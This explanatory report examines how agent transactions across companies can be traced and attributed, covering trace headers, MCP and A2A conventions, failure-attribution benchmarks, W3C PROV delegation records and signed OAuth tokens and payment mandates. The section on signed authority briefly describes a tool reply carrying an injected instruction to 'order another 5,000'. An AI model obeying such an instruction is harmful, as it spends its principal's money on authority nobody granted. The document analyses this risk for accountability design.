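X-Trace requires programs, devices and protocols to carry its trace information. Where some of them don't, part of the route becomes harder to trace or disappears. Adding X-Trace to existing software ranged from trivial to quite difficult. The researchers expected organisations to adopt it anyway, because each would immediately get a trace of its own part of the route.

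A lost report removes a step and its connections from the tree, and an investigator may mistake the gap for a failure. Sorting the remaining reports by time may still help.

Even when every report arrives, X-Trace can't naturally represent several requests that merge into one, because it allows each step only one parent, as traceparent does.

The destination address also creates a risk, because an attacker could name someone else's server and make devices across many networks send reports to it. Fonseca and colleagues expected pointers to keep this traffic small and proposed that devices limit how many reports they produce.

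### Why companies share identifiers but not reports

Tracing as companies use it today resembles X-Trace without the reporting between domains. Traceparent contains a task identifier and a parent, but no destination.

W3C originally planned to standardise a format for exchanging trace data as well as the headers. Its *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2018) listed this "Trace Interchange Format" as due in early 2020. A draft of the next charter, *PROPOSED Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2020), still listed the format but gave no completion date. By 2023, W3C had removed it from its list of planned standards. The 2025 charter doesn't bring it back, though it still gives the lack of a common format as a reason users can't build complete traces across different tools.

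As a smaller step, the working group also considered letting a company that restarted a trace return its new identifier in a response header, perhaps with information on where to ask for its records. The supplier would then have had a link to the stock company's trace as well. According to W3C's design notes, the group saw value in this but decided to let vendors experiment first. It hadn't settled whether the header should be required or how it would be passed back through several callers.

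Later drafts did include a response header, but few companies adopted it. http.dev's *Traceresponse*, a reference page for developers, reports that the editors removed the header in October 2025 and moved its contents into an existing header for server timings.

The charters don't explain why the interchange format disappeared, but incentives may be the reason. A traceparent value is 55 characters long, and it helps a company trace its own systems even if nobody else adopts it. Exchanging reports helps only when another company agrees to disclose information, and that company takes most of the risk while the requester gets most of the benefit. The charters also dealt mainly with tracing for customers who use several tracing tools, which is simpler than tracing across companies that don't trust each other.

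Two companies that both use OpenTelemetry can already produce spans in the same format, but a shared format alone would not have given the buyer access to the stock company's log. The buyer would still need to find out which company to ask, and the stock company would still have to decide whether to show its records to a stranger. X-Trace's pointers address the first problem, but its design leaves the second to each company's policy.

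## Tracing through agent protocols: MCP and A2A

W3C designed traceparent for web requests. Agents put their requests inside messages with their own formats, and some of those messages never travel over the web. MCP and A2A therefore need their own conventions for carrying trace context, and neither protocol requires it.

### How an MCP tool call travels

MCP connects a client, which belongs to the agent's software, to a server, which offers tools. Suppose the stock company runs an MCP server and the supplier's agent calls it through the supplier's gateway:

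1. The gateway fetches the server's list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts, and the agent's language model reads the entries to decide which tool to use.
2. The gateway sends a message containing the method `tools/call`, the tool's name and a quantity of 500.
3. The server runs the tool and returns the result.
4. The agent's software adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it chooses its next action.

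Each message has a request number so that the client can match the reply to it. The number is of little use in a dispute, because MCP's specification only forbids a client from reusing the number of a request that is still unanswered. The gateway could therefore send every order as number 2, as long as it received a reply to each one before sending the next.

If the stock company's server is on the internet, the message travels as the body of a web request, and traceparent could go in the headers as usual. But an MCP server can also run on the same computer as the agent. The two programs then exchange messages through a pipe, a channel that the operating system provides, and there are no headers to carry traceparent.

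Long-lived connections caused a different problem, because one set of headers could cover many messages. Until July 2026, an MCP server could keep a connection open and send its own requests back through it. Vance points out in *Agent Traces Need to Cross the MCP Boundary* that a single operation can also take several attempts, each with its own headers. In the July 2026 release of MCP, the client sends every message as a separate web request, and the server can no longer send independent requests in reply (Model Context Protocol, *Streamable HTTP*, 2026). For a simple call over the web, one set of headers now matches one message.

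A pause for human approval still splits a call in two. Suppose the stock tool asks for confirmation of large reservations:

1. The gateway sends the call as request 1.
2. The server replies that it needs an answer to the question "Reserve 500 cartons?"
3. Someone at the supplier approves, perhaps the next morning. (A careful reader of that question might also have caught the error.)
4. The gateway sends the whole call again as request 2, with the answer attached.

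The two requests share a trace-id only if the gateway stored the original trace context overnight and sent it again. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a fallback. The stock company's server can include its own identifier with the question, and the gateway returns it with the answer.

The July release also removed sessions. A server used to issue a session identifier that the client repeated on later requests, so both parties could use it to group calls. Now a server that needs to connect several calls returns a handle, such as a basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. Both companies may well write this shared identifier to their ordinary logs, which they don't sample. But a handle only connects calls to one server, so it wouldn't let anyone trace a call from the stock company back to the buyer.

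### SEP-414: trace context inside the message

Developers propose changes to MCP as numbered Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. SEP-414, by Cole (2025), in *Document OpenTelemetry Trace Context Propagation Conventions*, puts traceparent in the message itself, in a field called `_meta` that holds information about the request. The supplier's call would look like this, leaving out the version and capability fields that `_meta` must also contain:

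```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "reserve_stock",
    "arguments": { "quantity": 500 },
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-3f2a9c61d7b84e05-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The value has the same four parts as the web header, with the gateway's span as the parent. Because the value is in the message, it works over a local pipe as well as over the web.

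SEP-414 mostly records what developers were already doing. Names in `_meta` normally start with a prefix that shows who defined them, but the proposal makes an exception for `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` because existing software used the plain names. The exception matters because a trace would break if one company's software wrote `traceparent` and another's looked for `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, even though both supported tracing. The proposal has reached Final status, and the July release includes it among its minor changes.

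Nearly everything else is optional. The specification reserves the three names for OpenTelemetry trace context and requires their values to follow W3C's formats "when present". A client doesn't have to send traceparent, and a server that receives it doesn't have to continue the trace or record anything. By contrast, a server must reject any request that lacks the protocol version. Making trace context optional is defensible, since companies can have good reasons to withhold it, but it means an investigator can't count on finding it.

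SEP-414's security guidance is very brief. Cole notes that trace context may include correlation identifiers and tells developers to follow "existing data-handling guidance appropriate to their environment". Unlike W3C's standard, SEP-414 doesn't explain how a partner can link a caller's requests or how a stranger can forge identifiers, even though calling another company's tool is one of the main uses of MCP.

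A related proposal, SEP-2028, would forward values from `_meta` to HTTP headers, where gateways and monitoring tools can read them without opening the message. It was a pull request (a proposed change awaiting a decision) when Cole cited it, and the July release's list of changes doesn't include it. But that release requires clients to copy the method and the tool's name into headers, for much the same purpose.

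Trace context may end up in both places anyway if the gateway's web library adds its own traceparent header. The two values could then have different parent-ids, and SEP-414 has no rule for which one the server should follow.

### What toolkits and providers record

The Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026) describes the goal as "a single span tree" that starts in the agent's application and follows a call through the client, the server and whatever the server calls next. An investigator can build that tree only if every span reaches a database they can search.

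Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, a guide to the official Python toolkit, explains that servers built with it open a span for every message they receive. If both companies use the toolkit, the client adds trace context to each call and the server's span joins the client's trace, without any work by the developers. But nobody collects the spans until a developer installs an exporter, which sends them to a database. Without one, the supplier and the stock company could exchange trace context on every call without storing any spans. The Ruby toolkit only passes the three values through unchanged and leaves the tracing to the developer, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*.

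When another company runs the server, the server's spans usually stay with that company. A 2025 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer described an agent fetching a web page through an outside server. The agent's developer saw one opaque span for the whole call. To see the steps inside, the developer would have needed to own the server or get its provider to cooperate.

Google Cloud lets customers trace some calls to its remote MCP servers. Google Cloud's *Investigate MCP calls using Trace* explains that these servers accept a customer's traceparent if the sampled flag is set, and can generate a single span for a tool call. It also warns that some servers don't support tracing, that operations other than tool calls produce no spans, and that requests that fail an authorisation check may go untraced. This last exclusion would be a problem in a dispute over authority, where a refused request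 may be the most important evidence.

A span also contains less than a log entry. The Python toolkit's spans give the method, the protocol version, the request number and the tool name. For the order, the span would include `tools/call reserve_stock` but no quantity or unit. If the stock company had written the trace-id in its log, an investigator could use the trace to find the right entry, but the word "carton" would appear only in the log.

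### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

Records from different companies are easier to combine if their fields have the same names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* proposes names for what agents do, including `invoke_agent` for calling an agent and `execute_tool` for using a tool. An `invoke_agent` span can include the agent's identifier and version, the model it used and the conversation the call belonged to.

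Recording the chat history and the developer's standing instructions to the model is opt-in, a sensible default for text that may contain personal data or trade secrets. In the order example, however, the supplier's chat history is the most likely place to find how its agent understood "500 reserved", and the supplier would have to opt in to recording it before anything went wrong.

The names may still change, since OpenTelemetry labels the conventions "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository, which TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, describes as still in development and evolving independently. An investigator comparing two companies' spans will need to know which version of the conventions each company used.

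These fields help show what caused an action more than who authorized it. MCP clients and servers can also include self-reported names in each message, but the specification warns developers not to rely on them for security decisions. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for agents that run on the Kubernetes server-management system, proposes using the baggage header to carry the identifier of the user who delegated authority. Any program on the route could alter that value, so it is weaker evidence than a delegation signed by the user.

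### Two tracing extensions for A2A

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) illustrates A2A with a restaurant manager's agent that orders ingredients from suppliers' agents. A supplier's agent may use private information and call its own tools, but the restaurant needs no access to either. It only needs a reliable way to assign the work and follow the result.

In A2A, longer work becomes a task with its own identifier, and the task can pause until someone provides more information or authorisation. Both agents hold the identifier, so if the order were an A2A task, the buyer's and supplier's records could be matched even if the supplier restarted the trace. The stock company would not see the identifier unless the supplier passed it on.

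A2A's guidance for businesses recommends sending trace context in the usual web headers. This works for most A2A requests, but the headers contain only identifiers. Developers can add more information through extensions, which an agent lists in its Agent Card, a public description of what it can do. Two extensions take opposite approaches to tracing.

Google's sample extension returns a record of the work to the caller. Stephens, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *A2A Extensions*, describe a message called a ResponseTrace that lists the agent's steps, each one a call to a tool or to another agent. If the other agent supports the extension too, its own list can go inside the caller's. For the order, the supplier's reply might include:

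- Supplier's agent handles the order
  - calls the stock company's tool
  - calls the payment service

Aion, which publishes several A2A extensions, sends trace context only from caller to receiver. The caller can attach any of traceparent, tracestate and baggage, and the receiver passes them on to any service it calls. Aion tells servers not to return trace state in replies and to match records in "shared logging/tracing backends" instead. At an untrusted boundary, the receiver may ignore or replace the incoming context.

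Aion's design suits A2A's aim better, because the supplier's replies disclose nothing about how the supplier works. But the design depends on a shared database, which a single company or platform may have. The four companies in the order don't share one, so the buyer would have the trace-id 0af7 but nowhere to search for it.

Google's design needs no shared database, and it would show the buyer that the stock company exists. To do this, it discloses details that A2A lets the supplier keep private, such as which tools it uses and who owns them. The supplier also writes the ResponseTrace itself, so it could leave out a step. The trace probably wouldn't reveal the carton error either, because the stock tool is an MCP server that would appear as one tool call, and its reply didn't include a unit.

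A supplier could disclose less than in Google's design by returning only an address where the buyer can ask for the records, as X-Trace proposed.

### Following the order hop by hop

With A2A between the agents and MCP for the stock tool, the order's trace depends on a different condition at each hop.

| Hop | How trace context travels | The chain survives if | What remains if it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
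| Buyer's agent to supplier's agent | A2A, in a web header | The buyer sends it and the supplier continues the trace | The A2A task identifier, if the order became a task |
| Supplier's agent to its gateway | Through the supplier's own programs | Every program passes it on, even after a pause | The supplier's reference S-2207, if every program logged it |
| Gateway to stock tool | MCP, in `_meta` | The gateway writes it and the stock company's server reads and records it | Time and amount, or a handle if the tool returned one |
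| Supplier's agent to payment service | An ordinary web header | The supplier sends it and the payment company continues the trace | Time and amount |

The chain also survives a restart if the company records both identifiers. The first three hops must all be traceable to connect the buyer's order to the carton entry. The payment hop matters only for tracing the charge.

Agents make it harder to keep the trace intact on the hop inside the supplier, even though one company controls it. The supplier's agent receives the order over A2A and calls the stock tool over MCP, so its software has to read traceparent from a web header and later write it into a message. In between, the model may work for several minutes or the task may wait for a person. Dang and colleagues found that ordinary services often lost context when they queued work for later, and an agent's software could lose it the same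 way during a pause.

### Why calls are not causes

If tracing works at every hop, the investigator has a tree of which operation called which. For ordinary software, this is a fairly good guide to cause because the program's code determines how it handles each request. But a language model's next action can depend on anything in its context, including the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, earlier results and text from a web page it read an hour ago.

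The order's tree shows that the supplier's agent called the stock tool and the payment service, and that the reservation came before the charge. It doesn't show that the agent took the $12,000 charge from the total in the stock tool's reply, but the investigator can infer this because the two amounts match. A handle leaves similar evidence when it appears in one result and in the arguments of a later call. But a sentence that influenced the model without being copied into a later call may leave no matching text.

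The tool's description is an example. An MCP server specifies how long a client may treat its list of tools as fresh, and a client can subscribe to notices that the list has changed. If the supplier's software was still using a copy from before the change of unit, the model may have read a description that gave the unit as single items. That old description would be a major cause of the $12,000 charge. But the request that fetched it happened days earlier and belongs to another trace, or to none. On a server that worked like Google Cloud's, fetching the list wouldn't produce a span.

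Span links can represent some of these connections, because a span can have many links but only one parent. The supplier's software could link the charge to the reservation, and the reservation to the request that fetched the tool's description. A reservation that combines five customers' orders could also link to each order.

It is hard to know which links to add, because the software can determine what was in the model's context but not which parts of it affected the choice. Linking every step to all the earlier ones would create 435 links in a run of 30 steps (30 × 29 ÷ 2). Most would be irrelevant, and each would mean only that the model could have used an earlier result. The agent could instead state which results it relied on. This would give a much shorter list, but the agent's explanation might be wrong.

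A better test is to replay the step with one item removed from the context and see whether the agent still does the same thing. Hu and colleagues' κ is based on this comparison. Because a model can respond differently to identical input, the investigator would need to run the step several times both with and without the item.

### Finding the responsible step in a complete log

Several research groups have tested how well software can identify the cause of a failure when the record is complete. They give a model the log of a task that AI agents failed and ask it which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure.

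*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the problem and a benchmark, Who&When, which contains labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best of the paper's three methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, then among the strongest reasoning models, were not accurate enough for practical use.

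Scoring well is easier for identifying agents than for identifying steps. An agent may act many times in one run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent. In a dispute between two companies, a random guess would name the right one half the time.

Later results on Who&When show higher accuracy in locating the step. *DeFA* (2026) proposes a new method and also reports scores for an existing one that goes through the log step by step. On the benchmark's 184 failures, the existing method found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases, depending on the model, and came within three steps in about 60%. It named the right agent in 41% to 47%. Knowing the location to within three steps would help an engineer search a log of 100 steps, but in the order example, three steps either way would cover almost the whole transaction.

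*StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to convert each step into numbers. A separate model then scores how anomalous each step is given the steps around it, with extra weight on early steps. It significantly outperformed methods that rely on language models throughout, and cost much less to run. The carton error might still be hard for it to detect, because a successful order would also show 500 ordered, 500 requested and 500 confirmed.

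All these scores depend on labels for the decisive step, and people can disagree about which step that was. Who&When Pro, a successor that *ReCast* (2026) describes, gets its labels by experiment. Its developers took successful runs, introduced one controlled error into each and kept only those that then failed, so the cause of each failure is much better established than in a log labelled afterwards. They produced 12,326 failures across 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error.

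But the labels identify only the error the developers introduced, even if another agent should have caught it. If they had built the order example by changing the unit in a successful order, the label would identify the stock company's error but not the supplier's failure to check. *DeFA* notes that some of the benchmark's failures have more than one acceptable answer.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows for several steps that cause failure in one run, which fits the order better. It also asks models to explain each mistake and say what the agent should have done. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores these explanations from 1 to 10 by comparing them with human judgments. Two other judge models ranked the systems similarly, so the ranking doesn't seem to depend on the choice of judge, though all three could miss the same things.

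Investigating the order would be harder than any of these benchmark tasks. The methods choose among the steps of a single run, but the stock company changed its unit a week before the run began. No method could identify that change unless someone first thought to add the company's change records to the log.

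## Recording who acted for whom: W3C PROV and signed delegation

Trace headers link operations but have no field for the principal behind them. PROV, a family of W3C standards from 2013, gives organisations a common vocabulary for provenance, including a relation for one party acting on behalf of another.

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) builds the model from three kinds of element. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing, such as an order or a price. An activity, such as reserving stock, happens over a period of time. A PROV agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another PROV agent's activity. People, organisations and running software can all be PROV agents, so the term covers the purchasing manager, the buyer's company and the buyer's AI agent.

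Six relations do most of the work:

| Relation | Meaning | In the order example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity made use of an entity | The reservation used the supplier's request |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | The reservation produced the stock tool's reply |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity came from another | The supplier's bill came from that reply |
| wasAssociatedWith | A PROV agent had a role in an activity | The buyer's agent placed the order |
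| wasAttributedTo | A PROV agent bears some responsibility for an entity | The stock company set the unit of count |
| actedOnBehalfOf | A PROV agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility | The buyer's agent acted for the manager |

### The order as PROV statements

The order fits into 18 statements. The prefix before each colon shows which company issued the identifier.

```
wasGeneratedBy(buy:order, buy:ordering)
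wasAssociatedWith(buy:ordering, buy:agent, buy:instruction)
actedOnBehalfOf(buy:agent, buy:manager, buy:ordering)

used(sup:handling, buy:order)
wasGeneratedBy(sup:request, sup:handling)
used(sup:handling, stk:reply)
wasGeneratedBy(sup:bill, sup:handling)
wasDerivedFrom(sup:bill, stk:reply)
wasAssociatedWith(sup:handling, sup:agent)
actedOnBehalfOf(sup:agent, sup:company, sup:handling)

used(stk:reserving, sup:request)
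used(stk:reserving, stk:cartonUnit)
wasGeneratedBy(stk:reply, stk:reserving)
wasDerivedFrom(stk:reply, stk:cartonUnit)
wasAttributedTo(stk:cartonUnit, stk:company)

used(pay:charging, sup:bill)
wasGeneratedBy(pay:charge, pay:charging)
wasDerivedFrom(pay:charge, sup:bill)
```

An investigator can trace the $12,000 charge by following wasDerivedFrom links back from the charge to the bill, then to the stock tool's reply, and then to the carton unit. A wasAttributedTo link connects the carton unit to the stock company. No trace header would have led there, because the stock company chose the unit a week before the order.

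A second query finds on whose behalf the order was placed. It traces the order to the activity of ordering, then to the buyer's agent, and then to the manager. The second statement also identifies the manager's instruction, which PROV calls a plan. The instruction's text, "500 items at list price", is the best evidence of what the manager authorised.

The same query about the supplier's request for stock ends at the supplier's company. This is correct, since the supplier sells on its own account, but no delegation connects the manager to the 6,000 items. The only link is that the supplier used the manager's order, so the investigator has to compare the two quantities.

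Someone also has to decide which derivations to record. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. PROV doesn't specify how to establish that one thing influenced another, so with a language model it is still difficult to tell whether a call caused a later action.

### What follows from a delegation

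W3C's constraints document for PROV contains rules for adding statements to a record and for checking that the record is coherent. The rule for delegation is short:

actedOnBehalfOf(A, B, activity) ⇒ wasAssociatedWith(activity, A) and wasAssociatedWith(activity, B)

Software can therefore infer from the third statement in the order that the manager had a role in the ordering. It can't infer that the manager approved the details, because the rule allows the two PROV agents to have different plans or none.

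Delegation doesn't carry through a chain. Suppose the buyer's agent passes the job to a helper program, and the record says the helper acted for the agent in the same activity. The rule gives the helper, the agent and the manager a role in the ordering, but no rule adds that the helper acted for the manager. The omission is sensible, since a manager may trust an agent to place orders without letting it pass the job on.

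If the helper's delegation covers a different activity, such as checking prices, the manager gets no role in that activity. If the record leaves the activity out, the rules assume only that some unknown activity exists. A company that wants a readable chain of authority should therefore name the activity in every link.

Derivation isn't transitive either. If the supplier's bill had copied only a delivery date from the stock tool's reply, the bill would derive from the reply but not from the carton unit. The first query above returns a path for an investigator to examine, and each link needs its own justification.

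A delegation also has no time field, which matters when authority changes. In the server purchase that Reid and colleagues describe, the company could record each spending limit as an entity and note when the new limit replaced the old one. The record would then show that an agent read the old limit and closed the deal after that limit was replaced. An investigator would have to compare the times, because W3C's validity checks ignore clock times, which can differ between sources.

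### Linking records across organisations

PROV identifiers are designed to work across organisations. Each is a short form of a web address, so the supplier can refer to the buyer's order by the buyer's own identifier. A reference also doesn't disclose the contents of what it refers to. For example, Moreau and Missier use identifiers for archived emails that only W3C members can open.

If the supplier prefers its own number, it can record S-2207 and P-118 as alternates, meaning that both describe the same thing. The stock company's 90417 needs a different relation because it identifies a reservation that resulted from the order.

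Shared identifiers work only if each company is consistent about what counts as the same thing. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that a system can apply a rule for sameness that isn't written in any of its documents, even though every record is correct. Suppose a supplier's policy treats a reworded order as the same order, but its software issues a new identifier at every edit. A buyer who looks up the original identifier would find only part of the history, and no error would indicate that the rest exists. The supplier can use a PROV relation to mark each version as a specialisation of the general order, but only if it knows that the versions need linking.

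PROV also lets each company put its statements in a bundle, a named set that is itself an entity. A bundle can therefore have provenance of its own, such as who wrote it and when. An investigator could merge the four companies' bundles into a fifth and record that it derives from the others. The investigator should keep the originals, because a merged bundle doesn't by itself show which company made which statement.

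W3C's validity rules apply to each bundle separately, so two bundles can both be valid even if they contradict each other. *Linking Across Provenance Bundles* (Moreau and Lebo, 2013) describes bundles as "islands of provenance descriptions" and proposes a relation called Mention that would let the supplier refer to the order as the buyer's bundle describes it. W3C (2012) labelled Mention experimental and left it out of the main standards.

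### Telling the source about later records

A company that passes something on usually doesn't know what later users will record about it. W3C's note on access to provenance, PROV-AQ, offers a mechanism called pingback. If the buyer published its order on a web server, it would work like this:

1. The supplier fetches the order. The response includes the address of the buyer's provenance record and a second address for pingbacks.
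2. The supplier handles the order and writes its own record.
3. The supplier sends the address of that record to the buyer's pingback address.
4. The buyer can save the address, fetch the record, publish the address or ignore it.

If the stock company did the same for the supplier's request, the supplier could add the stock company's address to its own record. The buyer could then follow the order to the carton unit. For an order sent in an A2A message, the two agents would have to agree where in the message to put the addresses.

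Pingback resembles the report addresses in X-Trace, but it is optional for both the source and the later user. The supplier has little reason to volunteer a record that might be used against it. W3C also warns that spammers could flood a pingback address with useless links and offers no easy solution.

The note treats permission to read separately. A public order can have private provenance, and a server may return "not found" to hide that a record exists. A company can also let requesters choose how many earlier steps to include, which might make it easier to agree on a limited disclosure.

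It isn't clear how much demand there was for pingback. Miles, a member of W3C's provenance working group, agreed that it would be good to have evidence that pingback was useful, but he supported keeping it, partly because implementing it was optional.

The Common Provenance Model, which Rudolf Wittner and colleagues developed for biomedical research, includes the links between organisations in the provenance record. Each organisation writes its own bundle and adds connectors, which are entities that represent what it receives or sends. A backward connector represents something received and refers to the sender's bundle, while a forward connector represents something sent on. Derivations between the connectors let a reader follow the chain through an organisation without seeing the details of its work.

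In the order, the supplier's bundle would have a forward connector for its request and a backward connector for the stock tool's reply. The buyer could learn from these connectors that another organisation supplied the total, even if the supplier kept everything else private. Backward connectors are easier to make than forward ones, because a sender can't refer to a bundle that the receiver hasn't written yet and needs a later notice, such as a pingback.

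Wittner and colleagues demonstrated the model in 2022 on a research pipeline that ran from collecting a tissue specimen to training an AI to detect tumours. The provenance model became the conceptual basis for ISO 23494, a standard for provenance in biotechnology. Hospitals and laboratories share an interest in knowing where a specimen came from, but a supplier that hides its own suppliers for commercial reasons has less to gain from sharing provenance records.

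### PROV-AGENT and its shared database

In PROV's general terms, a prompt is an entity like any other. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for AI agents, their tools, each call to a model, and the prompt and response of that call. The record of a call also includes the model's name, provider and settings. PROV's existing relations connect all of these to ordinary tasks and data, so one query can trace a path from a sensor reading through an agent's decision to the effects of that decision.

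Developers mark each MCP tool in their code, and the software then records the tool's inputs and outputs each time the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model records prompts and responses. If the supplier's agent wrote down how it interpreted "500 reserved", these records would preserve that text.

Souza and colleagues applied the system to metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. For each layer of a part, sensors at the printing facility supply data, and a physics model at the laboratory's supercomputing centre predicts the results of several possible settings. An AI agent then uses GPT-4o, a cloud-hosted model, to choose a setting for the next layer. Each choice becomes an input to the next, so one error can affect all the layers that follow.

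They worked through five queries:

- What was the complete history of a decision, back to the first input?
- What did the agent decide at layer 2, which options did it have, and what reasoning did it give?
- Which prompt and response led to a surprising decision?
- How did a decision affect later steps?
- Where did faulty data originate, and how far did it spread?

The evaluation shows that the graph can hold the answers. It doesn't measure how often records go missing or how accurately people can find faults using the graph. The queries ran on a workflow that imitated the real one, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The answer to the second query also relies on the model's own explanation, which may not be the true reason for its choice.

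The work hardly crossed organisations, because both facilities belong to Oak Ridge. A central service collected their records, converted them to one format and stored them in one database. The cloud provider contributed no records. Oak Ridge's software recorded what it sent to the model and what came back, just as the supplier's log records its side of the call to the stock tool.

None of the five queries is about who authorised the agent, which is rarely in doubt at a single laboratory. The four companies in the order could each use PROV-AGENT internally, but they would still need identifiers, connectors and permission to join the results.

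### Signed evidence of authority

A PROV delegation is an assertion by whoever wrote the record. A signed token or mandate contains a statement from the party that granted the authority, or from a server acting for it, and the receiver can check the signature before doing anything.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the graph of who passed authority to whom from the graph of where information came from. A system needs both when an agent calls a tool. If the stock tool's reply had included "order another 5,000", the supplier's agent might have had the authority to place the order, but the instruction would have come from a source with no right to give it. PROV can represent both graphs, with actedOnBehalfOf for authority and wasDerivedFrom for information, though only as a description written by one of the parties.

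OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user within set limits. A server issues the program a token, and other services accept the token as evidence of permission. OAuth's token exchange standard, published in 2020, can include a chain of delegation in the token. If the buyer's agent passed the order to a helper program, the helper's token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "buyer-login-server",
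  "aud": "supplier-order-service",
  "sub": "purchasing-manager",
  "scope": "place-order",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering-helper",
    "act": { "sub": "buyer-agent" }
  }
}
```

The manager is the subject, whose authority the programs are using. The outer `act` (actor) names the program that now holds the token, and the inner one names the program that held it before. The token explicitly records the chain that PROV's rules do not infer, and the buyer's login server normally signs the whole chain.

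Under the standard, a service that receives the token must base its decision to allow or refuse the request only on the token's top-level contents and the current actor. The inner names, which identify earlier actors, are included only for information. The programs in the chain don't sign for themselves, so if the login server accepts the wrong program as the actor, it signs a token that names that program.

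The chain would end at the supplier in any case, because the supplier calls the stock tool with its own account and the token for that call would name the supplier as the subject.

The token also shows that the manager allowed the helper to place orders, but not that the manager allowed this particular order. Payment mandates are more specific. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with signed mandates for purchases by agents. In that version, an intent mandate set out what an agent could buy while its user was absent. A cart mandate listed the exact items and price, with signatures from both the merchant and the user.

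A mandate could have prevented the $12,000 charge, depending on its contents. An intent mandate with only the $15,000 ceiling would have allowed the charge. One for "500 items, total no more than $1,000" would have given the payment company grounds to refuse it. With a cart mandate, the supplier would have had to sign "500 items, $12,000", and the manager might have noticed that the price had risen from $2 to $24 each.

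### A supplier that records the wrong principal

Suppose the supplier's software confuses two customers and records customer B as the principal behind the buyer's order.

| Evidence | How the mistake appears | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| PROV statement | A valid delegation from customer B | The buyer's own record |
| OAuth token | Customer B's genuine token, filed with the wrong order | The token that came with the order, if the supplier kept it |
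| Payment mandate | Customer B's genuine mandate, filed with the wrong order | The items and price in the mandate |

PROV's validity checks wouldn't catch the error unless both companies had given the delegation the same identifier. With different identifiers, an investigator could merge the buyer's and supplier's bundles and the record could still pass with both delegations in it, because PROV lets a PROV agent act for several others at once. With the same identifier, the merged record would fail, because W3C's rules allow one identifier to describe only one delegation. The investigator would then know that the companies disagree, but not which of them is right.

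The supplier can't change the manager's name in a token without invalidating the signature, but it can still lose the token or attach the wrong one. A wrongly attached mandate is easier to notice because a mandate describes the purchase. The supplier could still mix up the mandates of two customers who order the same 500 items at the same price, unless each mandate also includes the order number.

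Signatures also don't correct errors made before signing. If several people at the buyer share the manager's login, a token will name the manager no matter who placed the order. Surapani and colleagues note that knowing which agent sent a request doesn't establish that the agent is allowed to perform the action for a particular person or task. Drawing on 89 primary sources, they found few documented deployments that reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what the person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards.

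The two kinds of evidence work best together. The payment company could record the signed mandate in PROV as an entity that its charge used. The record would then connect the mandate to the outcome, and the signature would support the part that the supplier might get wrong.

### Recorded, legal and moral responsibility

PROV uses "responsibility" loosely. Moreau and Missier's examples of association include an audience member at a panel discussion. In another example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All four are responsible in some way, but PROV doesn't specify "who bears responsibility and to what degree".

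A delegation in a PROV record is evidence about who is responsible for the order, but it doesn't settle the question. A court might ask whether the supplier's contract required it to check units, or whether the buyer had agreed to be bound by its agent's purchases. People might also blame the stock company for a careless change even if the change broke no contract.

Case argues that records should keep stable references separate from causal, legal and moral conclusions, so that people who disagree about blame can still refer to the same events. The supplier could then record "the stock company was at fault" as its own claim, in its own bundle. It shouldn't build that conclusion into an identifier the stock company also has to use.

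Hu and colleagues want provenance to do more than support the argument. Their rule, which ties responsibility to causal contribution (κ) and foreseeability, can be written as a formula:

share of party p = c × κ(p) × F(p)

F is 1 if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm and 0 otherwise, and c is the same for everyone. The shares and the remainder for institutions must add up to 1. Any party that has a positive κ and could reasonably have foreseen the harm must receive some share, so it can't avoid one by pointing to the complexity of the system.

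With κ close to 1 for both the supplier and the stock company, each receives a share c if both could have foreseen the error, and institutions receive 1 − 2c. But the conditions don't fix c. They allow 50% each with nothing for institutions, or 10% each with 80% for institutions. If the stock company never announced the new unit, so the supplier couldn't have foreseen the error, the supplier's share drops to zero. The result therefore depends heavily on people's yes-or-no judgement about whether a party could have foreseen the error.

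Hu and colleagues also divide responsibility into dimensions, such as law, professional practice and ethics, and give each a weight. Suppose the supplier scores 0.8 for practice and 0.2 for law. Its share of responsibility is 0.5 if the two are weighted equally, and 0.74 if practice has a weight of 0.9 and law 0.1. They accept that people will disagree about the weights, and see an advantage in having that disagreement in the open. This is the strongest part of their case, because an explicit weight is easier to challenge than an unexplained verdict.

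Their experiments support the narrower claim that monitors can be trained to predict, from the early steps of a run, whether an agent will fail. On four benchmarks, these monitors did substantially better than chance. In WebArena, a test of web navigation, one warning sign was a misdirected search about a quarter of the way through a run, which carried an estimated 51% risk of failure. Such predictions could help a company stop a run in time. But calculating κ also requires the probability of harm with one party's decisions neutralised, which a forecast of failure doesn't provide.

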